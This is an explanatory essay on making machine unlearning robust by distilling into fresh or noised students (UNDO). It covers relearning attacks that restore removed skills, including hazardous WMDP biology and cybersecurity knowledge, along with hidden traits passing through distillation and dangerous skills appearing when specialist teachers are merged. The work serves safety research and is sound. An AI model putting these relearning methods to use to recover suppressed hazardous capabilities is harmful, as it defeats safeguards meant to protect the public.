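Machine unlearning is training that aims to remove a chosen capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealised version of unlearning. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages. Both students matched it almost perfectly.

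The team then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and reported the best result for the attacker at each point. The student that had been bilingual regained Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same for 300-million-parameter models in arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

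### Why equal outputs can come from different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score on the unwanted task is g × k, where k is the stored knowledge and g is how strongly the model uses it. A related student starts as a copy of the original model, with k = 2 and g = 1, so its score is 2. The teacher's score is 0. If distillation minimises half the squared difference between the scores, each step changes the weights by

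change in g = −η × (g × k) × k

change in k = −η × (g × k) × g

The larger weight, k, moves more slowly, and both stop moving when g reaches zero. With small steps, k² − g² stays at 3, so training ends with g = 0 and k = √3 ≈ 1.73. The student then matches the teacher's score but has kept 87 per cent of the knowledge.

A fresh student might start with k = 0.1 and g = 0. Its output already matches the teacher's on this task, so distillation changes neither weight. The teacher may have plenty of stored knowledge, but the student learns only from the teacher's output, which is zero whatever the teacher's k. An attacker now trains both students towards a score of 2, with η = 0.1.

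| | Related student | Fresh student |
|---|---|---|
| Score after distillation | 0 | 0 |
| Stored knowledge, k | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Score after one relearning step | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Steps to regain half the original score | 2 | 18 |

Real networks spread knowledge over many weights, so the exact numbers mean little. The example shows only that two students can behave identically and still differ greatly in how fast they relearn.

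### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who wants to remove a skill rarely has an oracle, because making one requires filtering the training data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers that had unlearned the skill by one of three standard methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on other text. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees unwanted text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction.

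Unlearning itself was quick. In 100 steps, maximum-entropy unlearning raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, ten steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75 to 1.25 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent.

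Each unlearned model was then distilled into a randomly initialised student with the same architecture, using the original training data, including the Korean text. The unlearned models regained the skill quickly in relearning attacks. Their students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data. The weakest result came from representation misdirection in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of the unwanted problems, since a student can learn any ability that remains in its teacher's outputs.

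Distilling an unlearned model slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the team noted that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50 per cent on the unwanted problems under a relearning attack.

### How much the protection costs

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts with

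weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

and trains until it recovers 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the training data once. In the two-weight example, setting α to 0.6 and ignoring the noise shrinks k from 1.73 to 0.69. The attacker then needs 7 steps to regain half the score, compared with 2 for the related student and 18 for the fresh one.

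In the experiments too, a higher α made relearning slower but repair longer. At 0.6, repair took about 35 per cent of the original training data in the language task and 20 per cent in arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. However, Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. A teacher as large as the student adds about a third to the computation, so the saving could be small or disappear. The saving in labelling is clearer, because the developer has to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

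UNDO also resisted relearning better than three other methods on these tasks. One of them, UNDIAL, uses distillation too but doesn't damage the student's weights first, which suggests that distillation gives little protection if the student keeps its old weights.

The results were weaker on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, to remove the knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Relearning became slower, but accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 55 to 49 per cent with α at 0.25, and to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, with α at 0.6. Other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. The team blames the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data. This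 is plausible given how much data repair took in the small models, but a longer repair has not been tested on Gemma.

### Objections and evidence from 2026

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion called UNDO "brutally expensive" because it takes about 30 per cent of the compute of full training to get half the robustness of filtered retraining. The objection is weaker for developers who already distil a large model into a smaller one, since they only have to add an unlearning step first.

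The same commenter suspected that an unlearned teacher merely acts as a filter, producing noise on harmful text and behaving normally elsewhere. If so, a developer could train a classifier to skip the harmful text and distil from the original model. The team replied that the original model's predictions can leak information even on harmless text. Suppose a company has a public data centre in one city and a secret one in another. When the student trains on a harmless sentence about the public centre, a teacher that has learned both locations will give high probability to both cities.

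The team had some evidence for this. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, the student still did well on the unwanted material after they removed it from the distillation data. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also found that students could gain a teacher's knowledge of a domain missing from the distillation data. The team's filtering worked better with English and Korean, which have little in common. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, so the language task probably makes removal look easier than it would be in practice.

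The teacher also has to remain a good model. *DUET* (2026) distilled from a model that had unlearned so aggressively that its general abilities collapsed. The student lost much of its general knowledge and still didn't unlearn the target material effectively.

Other researchers are trying to make unlearning robust without training a new student. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) first confirmed that relearning can restore what a standard method suppresses. After unlearning, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Relearning on 60 examples raised this to 63 per cent, but only to 36 per cent if the model had also received the paper's added training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that targeting minor components of the model's internal representations also lowers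 accuracy after relearning. Methods like these could make distillation unnecessary for this purpose. But 60 examples is a mild attack compared with 8 million tokens of Korean, and Lee and colleagues found that earlier methods resisted some kinds of relearning but not others.

### A student that already has the skill

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student normally starts from the teachers' shared ancestor. If a developer makes the safety specialist unlearn a dangerous skill and then uses that specialist as a teacher, the student still has the skill in its weights, like the bilingual model that learned to imitate the oracle. Distillation may teach the student to stop showing the skill, but a short period of fine-tuning would probably bring it back.

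On-policy training gives even less reason to expect removal, though this is an inference, because Lee and colleagues trained on fixed text. Half of the text in their language experiment was Korean, so the bilingual student got constant feedback on the skill it was meant to lose, and it still relearned that skill quickly. A student that writes its own answers may seldom touch on the dangerous subject, so it would get little feedback on it. The other specialists also come from the same ancestor, and if they still show the skill, their feedback could reinforce it on the prompts they score.

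Using a randomly initialised student would not solve the problem, because it would write random tokens, and even a good teacher's scores on such text are of little use.

A developer would therefore have to remove the skill earlier, by unlearning it from the pretrained model, distilling the result into a fresh or heavily damaged model, and using that as the shared starting point. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, so the 35 per cent from the language task would mean 7 trillion tokens of distillation, though this is a very rough extrapolation from a model with 100 million parameters. The developer would also have to keep the original pretrained model private. NVIDIA published Ultra's, so an attacker could have started from that instead. Specialist training could also teach the skill again.

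Filtering a subject out of the training data is also less likely to keep out the related skill when the student and teacher start from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in text, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that model's answers to ordinary instructions, after removing everything related to spelling or counting letters. The copy's accuracy rose to 59.8 per cent. In a similar test, a student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 for its control. Copies of the original model also picked up the habit of answering in French from number sequences alone. They answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and for no other prompts.

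These teachers would readily show their skills on the right prompt, so the experiments don't establish that a suppressed skill can pass to a student through unrelated outputs. The risk should be lower for a student with newly initialised weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that a student must share its teacher's initial weights to acquire a skill this way, although Tang and colleagues saw weak transfer of preferences without shared initial weights.

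### Skills that appear only after merging

A student may also be able to do something none of its teachers can, as in Wang and colleagues' toy arithmetic task. NVIDIA's student may be another example, because it did better than its command-line teacher on data-science tasks, possibly because it also learned from the office-work teacher.

The same effect could produce a dangerous skill. In a hypothetical example, a harmful task has two stages with independent chances of success, and the developer won't release a model that completes the task more than 20 per cent of the time.

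| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Second specialist | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Student | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Both specialists pass the test, but the student fails it badly, even though it is only slightly worse than the better specialist at each stage. Testing the teachers individually can't show this failure, what the student retains from the shared ancestor, or what it has lost during distillation. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* found that students forgot part of what one teacher had taught them when they moved on to the next.

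The student therefore needs its own tests, including tasks that combine the specialists' domains and, for the most dangerous skills, relearning attacks on a copy of the student. A developer that trains new teachers from the student, as NVIDIA did for its second round, needs to repeat the tests after each round, because any hidden skill in the student passes directly into the new teachers' weights. The choice of tests also matters, since NVIDIA could see the gain in data science because Terminal Bench happens to include such tasks, and might have missed a similar gain in a field its tests didn't cover.
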